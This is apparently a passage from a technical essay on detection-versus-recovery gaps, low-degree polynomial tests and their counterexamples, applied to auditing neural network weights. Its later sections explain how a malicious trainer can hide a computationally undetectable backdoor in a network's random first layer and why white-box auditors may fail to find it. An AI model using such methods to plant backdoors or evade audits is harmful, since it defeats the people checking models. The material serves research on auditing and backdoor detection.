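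### Detecting a signal without finding it

Anyone who can recover a planted clique can also detect it, by checking whether the recovery method returns a clique of more than 2 log₂ n nodes. Some kinds of signal can be detected but not recovered, because a test may pick up the total effect of a signal that is too faint to locate.

Schramm and Wein study a case of this kind, the planted submatrix. The auditor receives a symmetric n × n table of random noise in which each entry has a standard deviation of about 1. Someone has chosen a random set of rows and the matching columns, and added a small amount λ to every entry where they cross. If n = 1,000,000, λ = 0.01 and about 31,600 rows are chosen, the sum of the entries above the diagonal rises by about 5 million. That is seven times its standard deviation of about 707,000, so the auditor can detect the signal. But the total for a chosen row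 rises by only 316, against a standard deviation of 1,000, which is too little to pick that row out from a million.

More sophisticated methods do not appear to help. Schramm and Wein let λ = n^(−a) and select each row with probability n^(−b), where b is less than 1/2. Adding up the entries detects the signal when a is below 1 − 2b. But they prove that when a is above 1/2 − b, even polynomials whose degree grows like a small power of n estimate which rows were chosen hardly better than a constant guess. When a is between 1/2 − b and 1 − 2b, detection is therefore easy while recovery appears to be hard. In the example b is 1/4, so this range runs from a = 1/4 to a = 1/2, and λ = 0.01 falls within it at a = 1/3.

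The ordinary degree-D advantage does not show this gap, because it is large whenever detection is easy. Schramm and Wein instead measured the smallest average squared error with which a low-degree polynomial can predict whether a given row was chosen. This error is defined using only the planted distribution. They also checked whether the gap came from an unfair choice of null distribution. If the null tables have the same means and correlations as the planted ones, adding up the entries no longer detects the signal. Other tests still detect it when a is below (4/3)(1/2 − b), so a smaller gap remains.

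Detecting a hidden clique and recovering it both seem to become possible in polynomial time when the clique's size reaches order √n. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) credits Schramm and Wein with proving that low-degree polynomials also fail at recovery below that size.

### Other families of algorithms

The low-degree method grew out of work on sum-of-squares programs, a series of convex optimisation problems with a parameter d. Given a graph with n nodes, the program computes an upper limit on the size of the largest clique. A larger d makes the program more powerful, but the running time grows to about n raised to a multiple of d. In *A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem*, Barak and colleagues prove that for a random graph the program's upper limit is at least n^(1/2 − c√(d/log n)), where c is a constant. The largest clique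 actually has only about 2 log₂ n nodes, so the program cannot rule out a clique of nearly √n nodes even when none is present.

Kunisky and Mao point out that this evidence is slightly weaker than the full conjecture. For a fixed d, the bound falls short of √n by a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any power of n, so it misses a narrow range of clique sizes.

To prove their bound, Barak and colleagues had to construct a false solution that the program would accept. They used a technique called pseudo-calibration, which makes the false solution match the planted distribution on low-degree polynomials. Schramm and Wein trace the low-degree method to this idea, which Hopkins and Steurer then developed into a way of studying detection problems directly.

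Statistical-query algorithms, another restricted family, can request averages over the data, which they receive with a limited error, but cannot examine individual data points. A single graph has no obvious sample to average over, so the usual analysis of cliques uses a two-sided version of the graph and treats each node's list of links as a data point. Statistical-query lower bounds also support the √n threshold, but they are not fully independent evidence, because for many detection problems a bound against low-degree tests implies one against statistical queries.

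The low-degree bounds apply directly to tests based on link and subgraph counts, and to the many spectral and message-passing methods that low-degree polynomials can approximate. Applying them to all other polynomial-time algorithms requires assuming the conjecture.

The main support for the conjecture is that it has agreed with the known algorithms for several problems. Schramm and Wein list planted clique, sparse principal component analysis (finding a direction with few non-zero coordinates in noisy data), community detection (finding groups of nodes that link more often to each other than to outsiders) and tensor principal component analysis (finding a signal in a noisy array with three or more dimensions). In each, the advantage at degrees around log n grows without limit where polynomial-time methods are known and stays bounded where none is known.

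These successes are matches with the best known algorithms, which nobody has proved to be the best possible. The matches are still informative because the calculation uses only the null and planted distributions, not the algorithms whose limits it reproduces. The record is not perfect, though. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites a work called *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*.

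## A sparse direction hidden in Gaussian noise

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which data vary most. In sparse PCA, the direction depends on only a few coordinates, as when a handful of genes out of thousands vary together. Like planted clique, sparse PCA has a statistical-computational gap. Theorists have shown that, across this gap, the amount of computation the best known method needs falls smoothly as the signal gets stronger.

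In the simplest version, the auditor receives a symmetric n × n matrix Y. Under the null distribution, Y is pure noise W, whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers (they follow the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the planted distribution,

Y = λuuᵀ + W.

Here u is a unit vector with ℓ nonzero entries. Each is 1/√ℓ or −1/√ℓ, and their positions and signs are random. The entry of uuᵀ in row i and column j is uᵢuⱼ, so the signal moves ℓ² entries of Y up or down by λ/ℓ.

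*Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (Hsieh, Kane and colleagues, 2026) uses the example ℓ = n^0.4 and λ = n^0.3. If n is 10 billion, ℓ is 10,000 and λ is 1,000. The signal shifts 10⁸ of the matrix's 10²⁰ entries by a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding up all the entries, which can reveal a planted submatrix, does not help here because the upward and downward shifts nearly cancel.

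### Where the simple tests fail

With unlimited time, the auditor can try every possible set of positions and signs. Each guess is a vector v with ℓ entries of +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, and its score is vᵀYv, a signed sum of ℓ² matrix entries. The correct guess scores about λℓ. In pure noise, a guess scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about √2 × ℓ, but because there are so many guesses, the highest score is about ℓ√ℓ times a factor that grows slowly with n. The auditor can therefore detect the signal once λ exceeds about √ℓ, or 100 in the example. No test can detect much weaker signals. These thresholds ignore logarithmic factors and constants. With both included, exhaustive search needs λ to be about 790, so it would still detect a signal of 1,000.

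When ℓ is well below √n, all known efficient methods need λ to be about ℓ, which is 10,000 in the example. Two simple tests show why these methods fail to detect a signal of 1,000.

The largest-eigenvalue test looks for a direction in which the matrix is unusually large. The eigenvalues of the noise reach about 2√n, or 200,000. *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA* (Ding, Kunisky and colleagues, 2019) cites a theorem that if λ is at most √n, the largest eigenvalue stays near 2√n and its eigenvector is almost perpendicular to u. If λ is greater, the largest eigenvalue rises to about λ + n/λ. The test would need λ to be more than 100,000, because it searches all directions and doesn't use the sparsity of u.

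The largest-entry test does use sparsity, since a signal concentrated on fewer entries shifts each of them more. But the largest of 5 × 10¹⁹ independent noise entries is about 9, so a shift of 0.1 is too small to detect. A variant called diagonal thresholding looks only at the n diagonal entries, where every shift is upward because uᵢ² is positive, but the noise there still reaches about 6. Both versions need λ/ℓ to be at least a few standard deviations, so the threshold for λ is about ℓ, ignoring logarithmic factors.

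If ℓ is larger than √n, the eigenvalue test works better. Overall, detection is impossible when λ is below about √ℓ, easy when λ is above the smaller of ℓ and √n, and apparently hard in between.

### Guessing part of the direction

Ding and colleagues found a family of algorithms that ranges from diagonal thresholding to exhaustive search. The auditor guesses only m of the nonzero entries of u, computes vᵀYv for every vector v with m nonzero entries, each +1 or −1, and compares the highest value with a threshold.

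A correct partial guess scores about λm²/ℓ. In pure noise, the luckiest guess scores about m√m, again up to a logarithmic factor. The signal grows faster with m than the noise does, and overtakes it when m reaches about (ℓ/λ)². Trying all the guesses takes about n^m steps, so the running time is about

e^((ℓ/λ)²),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Running times of this kind are called subexponential when the exponent grows more slowly than n. When λ is close to ℓ, m = 1 is nearly enough, and the method becomes diagonal thresholding. When λ is close to √ℓ, m has to be about ℓ, and the method becomes exhaustive search.

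A partial guess is also enough to recover the rest of u. Ding and colleagues make two noisier copies of the matrix, adding fresh noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other, so that the noise in the two copies is independent. They find the best v in one copy and multiply the other copy by it. This sums m signed entries in each row, and the rows where u is nonzero stand out. Another group independently found a different algorithm with essentially the same running time.

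In the example, (ℓ/λ)² is 100. The formula gives e^100 steps, or about 10⁴³, against e^10,000 for exhaustive search, a number with 4,343 digits.

These figures show how the cost scales, not the actual number of steps. There are already about e^2,000 ways to choose 100 of the 10 billion coordinates and give each a sign. With constants and logarithms included, the comparison of signal and noise requires m to be about 6,500 rather than 100. Ding and colleagues' theorem has larger constants and would require m to be about 83,000. This exceeds the 10,000 nonzero entries of u, so the theorem does not cover this example. There is still a saving over exhaustive search, but it becomes dramatic only for larger n.

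### Could a better algorithm exist?

An analysis of low-degree polynomials suggests that the running time cannot be improved much. Ding and colleagues prove that the degree-D advantage stays bounded for D up to (ℓ/λ)² if λ is below about 0.58√n. Up to logarithmic factors, the advantage becomes unbounded at the same degree.

Their calculation compares two directions, u and u′, drawn independently from the planted distribution. The squared advantage is the average over such pairs of

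Σ (λ²(u·u′)²/2)^d / d!,

where d runs from 0 to D and u·u′ is the sum of the products of their entries. In the example, two directions share only 0.01 nonzero positions on average, so u·u′ is almost always 0. Rare pairs that share many positions have a much larger u·u′, and higher powers give them more weight. They begin to matter when d is around (ℓ/λ)².

If the conjectured link between degree and running time holds, no algorithm can be much faster than the partial search. Ding and colleagues suggest treating the agreement between this prediction and the best known running time as a stress test of the conjecture. The test is more demanding than a match at one threshold, because the two must match at every signal strength in the hard region. However, Wein noted in 2025 that nobody had yet written down a proof that polynomials of about this degree succeed.

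A bounded advantage limits only how far the signal can move a polynomial's average. Hsieh and colleagues prove something stronger for one kind of polynomial, the signed count of any single shape of fixed size. In their example, this count has nearly the same distribution with the signal as without it, so no test based on that count can work. Ruling out largest-eigenvalue and largest-entry tests in this way would require extending the proof to shapes whose size grows like log n.

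Results on Markov chain methods provide separate evidence. These methods start with a set of m coordinates and repeatedly make small random changes, usually favouring those that raise the score. In *Free Energy Wells and Overlap Gap Property in Sparse PCA*, Ben Arous, Wein and Zadik (2020) study recovering u when all its nonzero entries are positive. They prove that, from a bad starting point, a natural class of these methods needs at least about e^((ℓ/λ)²) steps, however strongly it favours higher scores, because the walk gets trapped among sets that have little in common with u. Their proof requires λ to be well below (ℓn)^(1/4), which is about 3,200 in the example. When ℓ is well below n^(1/3), the proof covers the entire hard region.

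This result is more informative than the failure of Jerrum's random walk on planted cliques, because the class of walks it covers includes one about as fast as the best known algorithm. If m is about (ℓ/λ)², a walk for sparse PCA that ignores the scores visits all the sets of m coordinates in about the time that algorithm takes. Ben Arous and colleagues show that no other setting of the walk does much better.

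Theorists have also shown that a fast algorithm for sparse PCA in parts of the hard region would yield a fast algorithm for planted clique. This result cannot be used to prove that sparse PCA takes as long as predicted, because exhaustive search solves planted clique in about n^(log n) steps. For large n, that is far less than e^(n^0.2), the predicted running time for sparse PCA when ℓ = n^0.4 and λ = n^0.3.

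### Making the signal stronger

Doubling the signal divides the exponent, (ℓ/λ)², by four. If the auditor can obtain more matrices with the same u but independent noise, averaging r matrices reduces the noise by a factor of √r. This has the same effect as multiplying λ by √r, so it divides the exponent by r. In the example, four matrices lower the exponent from 100 to 25, and a hundred lower it to 1.

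With 2,000 matrices, the auditor can use diagonal thresholding. The shift in each affected diagonal entry grows from 0.1 to about 4.5 standard deviations. Roughly a hundred of these entries exceed 6.8 standard deviations, whereas pure noise produces any such entry only about one time in twenty. A test that was previously beyond any computer now requires the auditor to read 2 × 10¹³ numbers, which takes less than six hours at a billion a second.

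The same tradeoff appears when the data are individual samples. Suppose the auditor has N samples with n coordinates each, and the variance is 1 + β along u and 1 in every direction perpendicular to u. Then β√N replaces λ, and the exponent is about ℓ²/(β²N), so doubling the number of samples halves the exponent. If β is around 1, exhaustive search needs about ℓ samples and the efficient methods need about ℓ². For ℓ = 10,000, the auditor would need about 100 million samples to avoid an exhaustive search that could never finish.

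Wein advises people who meet a hard problem of this kind to make it easier, for instance by collecting more data. The new data must contain the same signal. An auditor with only one matrix and no way to get another cannot average away its noise.

Extra data can also reduce the running time abruptly. Let n again be 10 billion, but ℓ be 10 million, which is larger than √n. The formula gives e^10,000 steps when λ is slightly below √n = 100,000, but the largest-eigenvalue test works in polynomial time when λ is slightly above it. By contrast, doubling λ from 10,000 to 20,000 only reduces the number of steps from e^1,000,000 to e^250,000.

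### Uneven signals and untidy noise

The hard cases have nonzero entries of about equal size, so someone who wanted to hide a direction would do best to spread it evenly over its nonzero coordinates. If one entry of u in the main example were 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would raise the corresponding diagonal entry by 10 instead of 0.1, and diagonal thresholding would detect it at once. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis with Energy Profile Dependent Sample Complexity* (2025) gives a polynomial-time method with better guarantees for uneven signals, but leaves open how large their statistical-computational gap is.

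Diagonal thresholding also depends on knowing the noise. If some coordinates naturally vary more than others, the largest diagonal entries may be unrelated to a hidden direction. The standard method for general data is a convex optimisation problem, which existing programs need at least about n⁴ steps to solve. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (Iakovidis and Pensia, 2026) reduces this to about n² for very sparse directions. Its algorithm either certifies that no direction with ℓ nonzero entries has a variance above 2, or returns evidence of a less sparse pattern with a variance of at least 1. It still needs about ℓ² log n samples, so it does not close the gap. But for a million coordinates, ignoring constants, it reduces the number of steps from 10²⁴ to 10¹², even though both count as polynomial time.

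## A planted solution to random parity equations

Low-degree polynomials fail on planted cliques and sparse directions at about the same signal strength as every known fast algorithm, but they also fail on some parity equations that a textbook method solves in seconds. The conjecture that links degree to running time therefore applies only under certain conditions, and its value to an auditor depends on whether those conditions hold for trained models.

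The problem has n unknown bits and m equations. Each equation picks three of the bits at random and gives the parity of their sum, as in

x₂ + x₅ + x₉ = 1 (mod 2),

which holds if an odd number of the three bits are 1. Under the null distribution, the right-hand sides are fair coin flips. Under the planted distribution, someone picks a secret assignment of 0s and 1s and fills in the right-hand sides that it produces. The auditor sees all the equations and must say which case applies.

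Suppose n = 1,000 and m = 5,000. If the right-hand sides are coin flips, a given assignment satisfies all the equations with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, so the chance that any of them works is at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰⁴. The equations therefore contain more than enough information to separate the two cases.

Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, quickly distinguishes the two cases. The auditor takes an equation that contains x₁ and adds it to every other equation that contains x₁. Since 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic, x₁ disappears from those other equations. After the auditor has done the same for the other bits, at least 4,000 equations have no bits left on the left-hand side. In the planted case these are all 0 = 0, while in the null case each is independently 0 = 0 or 0 = 1 with equal probability. This takes about 5 billion single-bit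 operations. Even n + 20 equations would be enough to keep the false-alarm rate below one in a million.

### Sets of equations that cancel

To write tests as polynomials, treat the left-hand sides as fixed and replace each right-hand side with y, which is +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Let y_S be the product of the y's for a set S of equations. Under the null distribution, y_S averages 0. Under the planted distribution it also averages 0 if some bit appears an odd number of times in S, because that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if every bit appears an even number of times, the bits cancel and y_S is always +1. The calculation used for cliques then gives

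(degree-D advantage)² = 1 + (number of cancelling sets with at most D equations).

The smallest cancelling set is a pair of identical equations. With 1,000 bits, the average numbers are roughly as follows.

| Equations in the set | m = 5,000 | m = 31,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 140 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 16,000 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.7 million |

The second column is for m = n^1.5, where low-degree tests begin to work. The auditor can find the 140 sets of four equations and add up the right-hand sides in each. Every total is even in the planted case, but only about half are in the null case.

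With 5,000 equations, there is usually no cancelling set of six or fewer, so tests of degree up to 6 are almost useless. A system contains about one cancelling set of eight on average, among 10²⁵ candidates. As n grows with m fixed at 5n, the size of the smallest cancelling set grows in proportion to n. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a known example in which polynomials are useless up to a degree proportional to n. By the usual rule of thumb, detection should then take exponential time, but elimination takes only about n³ steps.

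Elimination succeeds because each equation that it reduces to 0 = 0 or 0 = 1 is the sum of a cancelling set, typically one with hundreds of equations. Written as a polynomial, the check on such a set has a degree in the hundreds. Elimination finds these sets by algebra, without searching for them.

### A few wrong equations

Suppose that each right-hand side has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The equations can still be distinguished from random ones in principle, because the secret assignment satisfies about 4,950 of the 5,000, while no assignment satisfies more than about 3,800 if the right-hand sides are coin flips. But a check that combines 500 equations comes out right only if an even number of them are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + 0.98⁵⁰⁰)/2, or about 0.00002 more than one half. By the coin bound, the auditor would need billions of such checks to detect that difference,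 and elimination produces only 4,000.

Small cancelling sets are much less sensitive to errors. A set of four still gives the correct result 96 per cent of the time, so the low-degree test for 31,600 equations works despite the noise that makes elimination fail.

The auditor can still try elimination on random batches of about 1,000 equations, hoping for a batch with no errors. This takes about 23,000 attempts, which is feasible. With 10,000 bits it takes about 4 × 10⁴³ attempts, which is not. According to *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (Holmgren and Wein, 2020), the low-degree prediction seems to hold again once the equations contain a small amount of noise. This is why theorists restricted the conjecture to problems with noise. Some lattice-based assumptions in cryptography are also about noisy linear equations.

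Some systems of equations are still easy to solve with noise, however. In *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller*, Błasiok, Lou and colleagues (2026) construct systems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves even at a noise rate of one third. Their equations overlap little, which rules out small cancelling sets and which others had taken as a sign of hardness. But the equations are chosen so that solving them amounts to decoding an error-correcting code. Each equation also involves many more than three bits, and the number of equations grows faster than any power of n.

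### A vector of signs in a random subspace

At least one other algebraic method besides elimination beats low-degree polynomials. Suppose the auditor receives n + 1 points in n-dimensional space. Under the null distribution, their coordinates are independent Gaussians. The planted distribution is the same except along one hidden direction u, where each point's coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. If the auditor writes the planted points as the rows of a table, the n columns span a subspace that contains a vector of +1s and −1s. Low-degree tests need about n² points to detect this vector.

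For any n + 1 points in n dimensions, the auditor can compute numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, not all zero, such that the points multiplied by these numbers add up to zero. The same relation holds for the points' positions along u, which are all +1 or −1, so some choice of signs makes the c's add up to zero. With three points, for example, the numbers might be 0.7312, 0.4185 and 0.3127, and 0.7312 − 0.4185 − 0.3127 = 0.

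Trying every choice of signs would take about 2ⁿ steps. The LLL algorithm, which Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász published in 1982, finds the right one in polynomial time. It searches a lattice for short vectors, but is only guaranteed to find one at most exponentially longer than the shortest. That is enough if the auditor knows the c's to sufficiently many digits, because then no wrong combination of whole numbers in that range comes as close to zero. Two groups used this approach in 2022 to beat low-degree predictions. But the method needs the last digits to be right, and Buhai and colleagues note that even a vanishing amount of random noise defeats it.

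### Hopkins's conjecture and its conditions

In 2018, Hopkins formulated a conjecture meant to exclude such cases. As Holmgren and Wein restate it, the data are a list or array whose positions carry labels from 1 to n, such as the nodes of a graph. Under the null distribution, all the entries are independent. The planted distribution must be symmetric, meaning that shuffling the labels doesn't change it. Polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c), for some constant c > 0, must be nearly useless for telling the two distributions apart. Before the test, a random process replaces a fixed share of the planted entries with fresh draws from the null distribution. Hopkins conjectured that no polynomial-time test then achieves strong detection, however small this share is. Even if the conjecture is true, there could still be a fast test that catches only some of the planted objects.

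Holmgren and Wein found two problems with the conjecture, both by using error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after some symbols have changed. In one binary code they use, any group of fewer than about n/30 bits of a random codeword is distributed exactly like coin flips, so polynomials of lower degree cannot distinguish codewords from random strings. But a fast decoder can detect noisy codewords, because it corrects up to about n/60 wrong bits and a random string is almost never that close to a codeword. The decoder needs the bits in their original order, so this example violates the symmetry condition and shows that the conjecture is false without it.

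Their other example meets all the conditions but uses real numbers as entries. A single real number can store both a symbol and its position in the codeword, so the order of the symbols can be recovered after the entries are shuffled. The noise replaces some entries but leaves the others exactly as they were. Holmgren and Wein suggested adding a little noise to every entry instead, which makes this construction fail.

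### The refutations of 2025 and 2026

The version for symmetric arrays of bits remained open until 2025, when Buhai and colleagues refuted its general form. That form applies the rule of thumb about degree and running time to every degree. Their counterexample hides a polynomial p, defined over a finite number system, in a random graph. This polynomial is unrelated to the ones used as tests. For about n/2 random values α, the planted graph records α and p(α) in binary, using the links to about 2 log₂ n special nodes. The other links are random, and a final shuffle hides which nodes are special.

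A polynomial with d unknown coefficients can take any values at fewer than d points. Small sets of links therefore look like coin flips, and tests of degree up to almost n fail. But an auditor who guesses the special nodes in the right order can read off the pairs and run a known decoding algorithm to find p. Noise leaves many pairs intact because each occupies only 2 log₂ n links, and the algorithm works even if most of the others are wrong. Guessing takes about n^(2 log₂ n) attempts, which is far fewer than the conjecture predicts for such a high degree but still about 10⁶⁰ for n = 1,000.

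This left open whether low-degree failure at least rules out polynomial-time tests. Songtao Mao (2026) shows in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that it does not. The paper is a preprint, and Mao reports using ChatGPT models for help with the proofs and checking every proof independently.

Each node has a hidden string of on the order of log n bits, and the strings of two nodes determine whether the nodes are linked. For any fixed node, a polynomial of degree at most r in the bits of the other node's string determines whether the two are linked, where r is a constant of at least 3. The hidden strings are chosen so that any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) links is distributed exactly like coin flips.

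The test picks a group of reference nodes, again of order log n, and about √n other nodes. For each of the other nodes, it lists the links to the reference nodes and products of several of these links. In a random graph, the √n lists are almost certainly linearly independent. In the planted graph, every item in a list is a polynomial of limited degree in the same few hidden bits. There are too few such polynomials for all the lists to be independent, so elimination finds a dependence among them.

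Noise does not prevent this if its rate is a small enough constant. Each list depends on so few links that many lists are unaffected by noise, and these alone are enough to produce a dependence. The test takes about n² steps, no more than reading the graph. Noise therefore makes long checks on the original equations fail, but, contrary to common belief, it does not make elimination fail in general.

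These counterexamples are artificial, and none gives a faster algorithm for planted clique or sparse PCA. Buhai and colleagues argue that for well-studied problems like planted clique, decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms may be as strong a sign of hardness as any. They recommend significant caution for new problems that few people have tried to solve. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise is added, but nobody has found a natural condition that does this.

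### What a small advantage does rule out

Hsieh and colleagues ask when a small advantage implies that a polynomial's whole distribution, not only its average, is nearly the same in both cases. They assume some noise has been added.

The strongest result is for symmetric lists of n bits, where shuffling makes everything except the number of 1s irrelevant. If the advantage is close to 1 up to a degree of order log n, no test of any running time can detect the noisy signal. The conjecture is true in this case, but the problem is hard because there is too little information, rather than too little computing time.

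For lists of n real numbers with Gaussian noise, the theorem covers all tests based on symmetric polynomials of degree up to a small multiple of log n / log log n, including tests that combine many such polynomials. This degree is very low, since log n / log log n is only about 8 for a trillion numbers.

The results for matrices, which make up most of a neural network, are much weaker. They cover only the signed count of a single shape, as in the sparse PCA example, and not even a test that combines the counts of two shapes. Hsieh and colleagues also think the strong result for bits is probably false for matrices.

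### Do the conditions hold for trained weights?

Computing a degree-D advantage requires the averages of many polynomials under the null distribution. These are easy to calculate for a random graph because its links are independent, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that honest training produces. The weights usually start as independent random numbers, but training adjusts them all to fit the same data. An auditor could estimate a few averages by training many clean copies of a small network, but doing this for a large language model would take far too much computation.

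Dependence among the entries can also make the prediction wrong. In a second example, Buhai and colleagues start with random matrices that have no positive eigenvalues, then give each planted matrix one small positive eigenvalue. Polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) cannot tell the two kinds of matrix apart, but computing the largest eigenvalue does so in polynomial time, even after noise is added. Low-degree polynomials can approximate the largest eigenvalue, but not precisely enough to detect such a small change. Mao also cites a more natural problem, finding a low-dimensional pattern in partly corrupted data. There too, the low-degree prediction fails and the null entries are dependent.

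Trained networks have only part of the required symmetry. If training starts from independent random weights, shuffling the hidden units within a layer leaves the distribution of trained networks unchanged. But the inputs are not interchangeable, since each belongs to a particular pixel or word, and an auditor can use this information. The rows and columns of a weight matrix also refer to different things, so they would have to be shuffled separately. When the three axes of a three-way array are shuffled separately, a polynomial-time algorithm can find Buhai and colleagues' hidden polynomial. The analogy is loose, because two of that array's axes are extremely short.

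The noise condition raises a different problem, because an auditor with white-box access reads the weights exactly as stored. If a backdoor contains exact logic, such as a signature check, or leaves exact algebraic relations among the weights, methods like elimination and LLL may detect it even where low-degree tests fail. A malicious trainer could respond by adding small random changes to the weights, which many networks tolerate, but Mao's example shows that this would not necessarily remove every algebraic trace.

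Whether or not Hopkins's conditions hold, a low-degree bound may not cover tests that involve running the model. When a network with 100 layers processes an input, it can multiply together weights from all 100 layers. A single output can therefore have a degree of 100 or more as a function of the weights, whereas the natural logarithm of a billion, for a model with a billion weights, is about 21.

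These mismatches mostly weaken claims that detection is hard. If every low-degree statistic of a model's weights looks normal, that is reason to doubt audits based on simple averages and correlations, but only weak evidence that no other fast audit would work. The unknown null distribution also weakens claims that detection is easy. A test for a planted clique or a sparse direction needs a threshold for abnormal values, which the auditor cannot set without clean models for comparison.

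The difficulty with the null distribution does not affect results that rest on other grounds. The number of random queries needed to find a rare failure does not depend on how the weights are distributed, and the signature backdoor is safe from black-box auditors as long as one-way functions exist. The difficulty also does not arise for weights drawn at random and never trained, as in the first layer of the networks for which Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability.

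## Neural networks whose random first layer hides a backdoor

In some neural networks, the designer fills the first layer with independent Gaussian random numbers and trains only the later layers, which saves computation and often works well. The distribution of the first layer's weights without tampering is therefore known exactly, so detecting tampering there is a well-defined statistical problem. The auditor must decide whether the weights are independent draws from that distribution or whether somebody arranged them.

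Goldwasser and colleagues describe two networks whose random first layer hides a backdoor. They argue that no polynomial-time auditor can tell whether the backdoor is there, provided that certain well-studied problems are computationally hard. The auditor has white-box access to the network and also sees the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have drawn. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer.

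### Gaussian points in thin layers

One of the two networks uses cosines. It has d inputs, and each hidden unit has a list of d random weights, g, and a random shift b between 0 and 1. For an input x, the unit outputs

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is the sum of the products of weights and inputs. The trained part of the network takes a weighted sum of these outputs and reports whether it is positive or negative.

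Each hidden unit's weights are the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so the auditor has one point per hidden unit. In a clean network, the points' positions follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, along every direction. In an altered network, the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along one secret direction but are still Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Theorists call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes".

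An auditor who knew the secret direction could measure each point's position along it and see the layers immediately. To an auditor who didn't know it, the usual statistics would look normal. With d = 100, the layers in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof are at most 1/20 of a standard deviation apart. The bell curve hardly changes over that distance, so the crowded layers and the empty gaps between them cancel out in any smooth average. The variance along the secret direction differs from 1 by less than one part in 10³⁰⁰⁰, and the average of a polynomial in a point's coordinates doesn't change noticeably unless the polynomial's degree is above 10,000.

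The failure of polynomials does not by itself show that the problem is hard, because the LLL algorithm succeeds where they fail on a similar pattern with two layers of zero thickness. LLL fails on the pancakes because they have thickness, but another algebraic method might still work, so the theorem needs stronger evidence.

That evidence comes from cryptography. Learning with errors (LWE) is the problem of solving noisy linear equations in which only remainders matter, like the noisy parity equations but usually with a much larger modulus than 2. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced a version with Gaussian coefficients. Each equation consists of a Gaussian point y and the number

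z = γ(y·s) + e (mod 1),

where s is the secret direction, γ is a scale factor, e is a small random error and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to tell these numbers from uniformly random ones. The pancakes are the points y for which z is close to one fixed value.

Bruna and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm for this task would give a fast quantum algorithm for certain problems about short vectors in every lattice. A good detector for this kind of backdoor would therefore be a breakthrough in codebreaking. They add that their result can be read as opening a new route for quantum attacks on lattice problems. Their argument needs a quantum computer to convert one problem into the other, but *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) removes that requirement by reducing ordinary LWE to the continuous version.

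Extra data makes sparse PCA easier, but according to *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024), the pancake problem stays intractable however many samples there are. A cosine network with ten times as many hidden units is therefore no easier to check in this sense. An auditor with unlimited time could try one direction after another until the layers appeared, so this alteration is only computationally undetectable.

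### A fast audit would solve the lattice problem

If an auditor had a fast test for altered networks, the same test could be used to detect pancakes in raw random numbers. Someone with a set of points of unknown origin could use them as the first layer, train the rest of the network in the prescribed way, and give the result to the auditor. The network would have exactly the distribution of an honest one if the points were Gaussian, and exactly that of an altered one if they were pancakes. The auditor's answer would therefore classify the points, with the same error rates as the test on networks. Training takes only polynomial time, so the whole procedure would be a fast way to detect pancakes, and none exists if the lattice problems are hard.

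Unlike a low-degree calculation, this argument needs no formula for the distribution of trained weights, because the same training procedure produces both kinds of network. The networks also remain indistinguishable after any further polynomial-time processing, such as fine-tuning every layer or compressing the weights, as long as clean and altered networks are treated alike. However, the secret may stop working after such changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the cosine backdoor can survive further training.

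### How much the cosine secret is worth

Someone who knows the secret can flip the classification of any input, except those on which the network is almost undecided, by adding a fixed change to it. Goldwasser and colleagues can confine the change to a small share of the input's coordinates by hiding the pancakes in only those coordinates. If the input has 10,000 coordinates, the change might affect 100 of them and have a total length of 20 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). But the underlying lattice problem then has dimension 100, not 10,000. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, and does not establish that a problem of this size is too hard to solve in practice.

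The change is the same for every input, so anyone who has a single input from before and after the change can subtract one from the other and apply the difference to other inputs. An auditor with such a pair could also measure the first-layer weights along the recovered direction and see the layers. In this respect the backdoor is much more fragile than the signature backdoor.

A more serious weakness is that the secret gives its owner no real advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that people without the secret can efficiently find better ways to change the output. This is plausible because changing an input by a length of 1 in almost any direction moves each unit's g·x by about 1, which is a whole period of the cosine. The units' new outputs are then practically unrelated to the old ones, so a few random changes of this size,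 one twentieth the length of the secret change in the example, would probably flip the classification.

The undetectability theorem implies that such methods must also work on clean networks, since otherwise an auditor could use them to test for the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues presented their construction partly as an obstacle to certifying that a classifier is robust to small input changes, but even clean cosine networks of this type are not robust. The theorem still shows that an auditor who can see all the weights may be unable to detect a secret pattern in them, though in this case the pattern gives its owner little advantage over others.

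### A sparse direction in a ReLU network

The other network uses ReLUs instead of periodic units. It averages the outputs of the hidden units and compares the average with a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the training data. In an altered network, the first-layer weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. Detecting this extra variation is a sparse PCA problem in which each hidden unit's weights are one sample.

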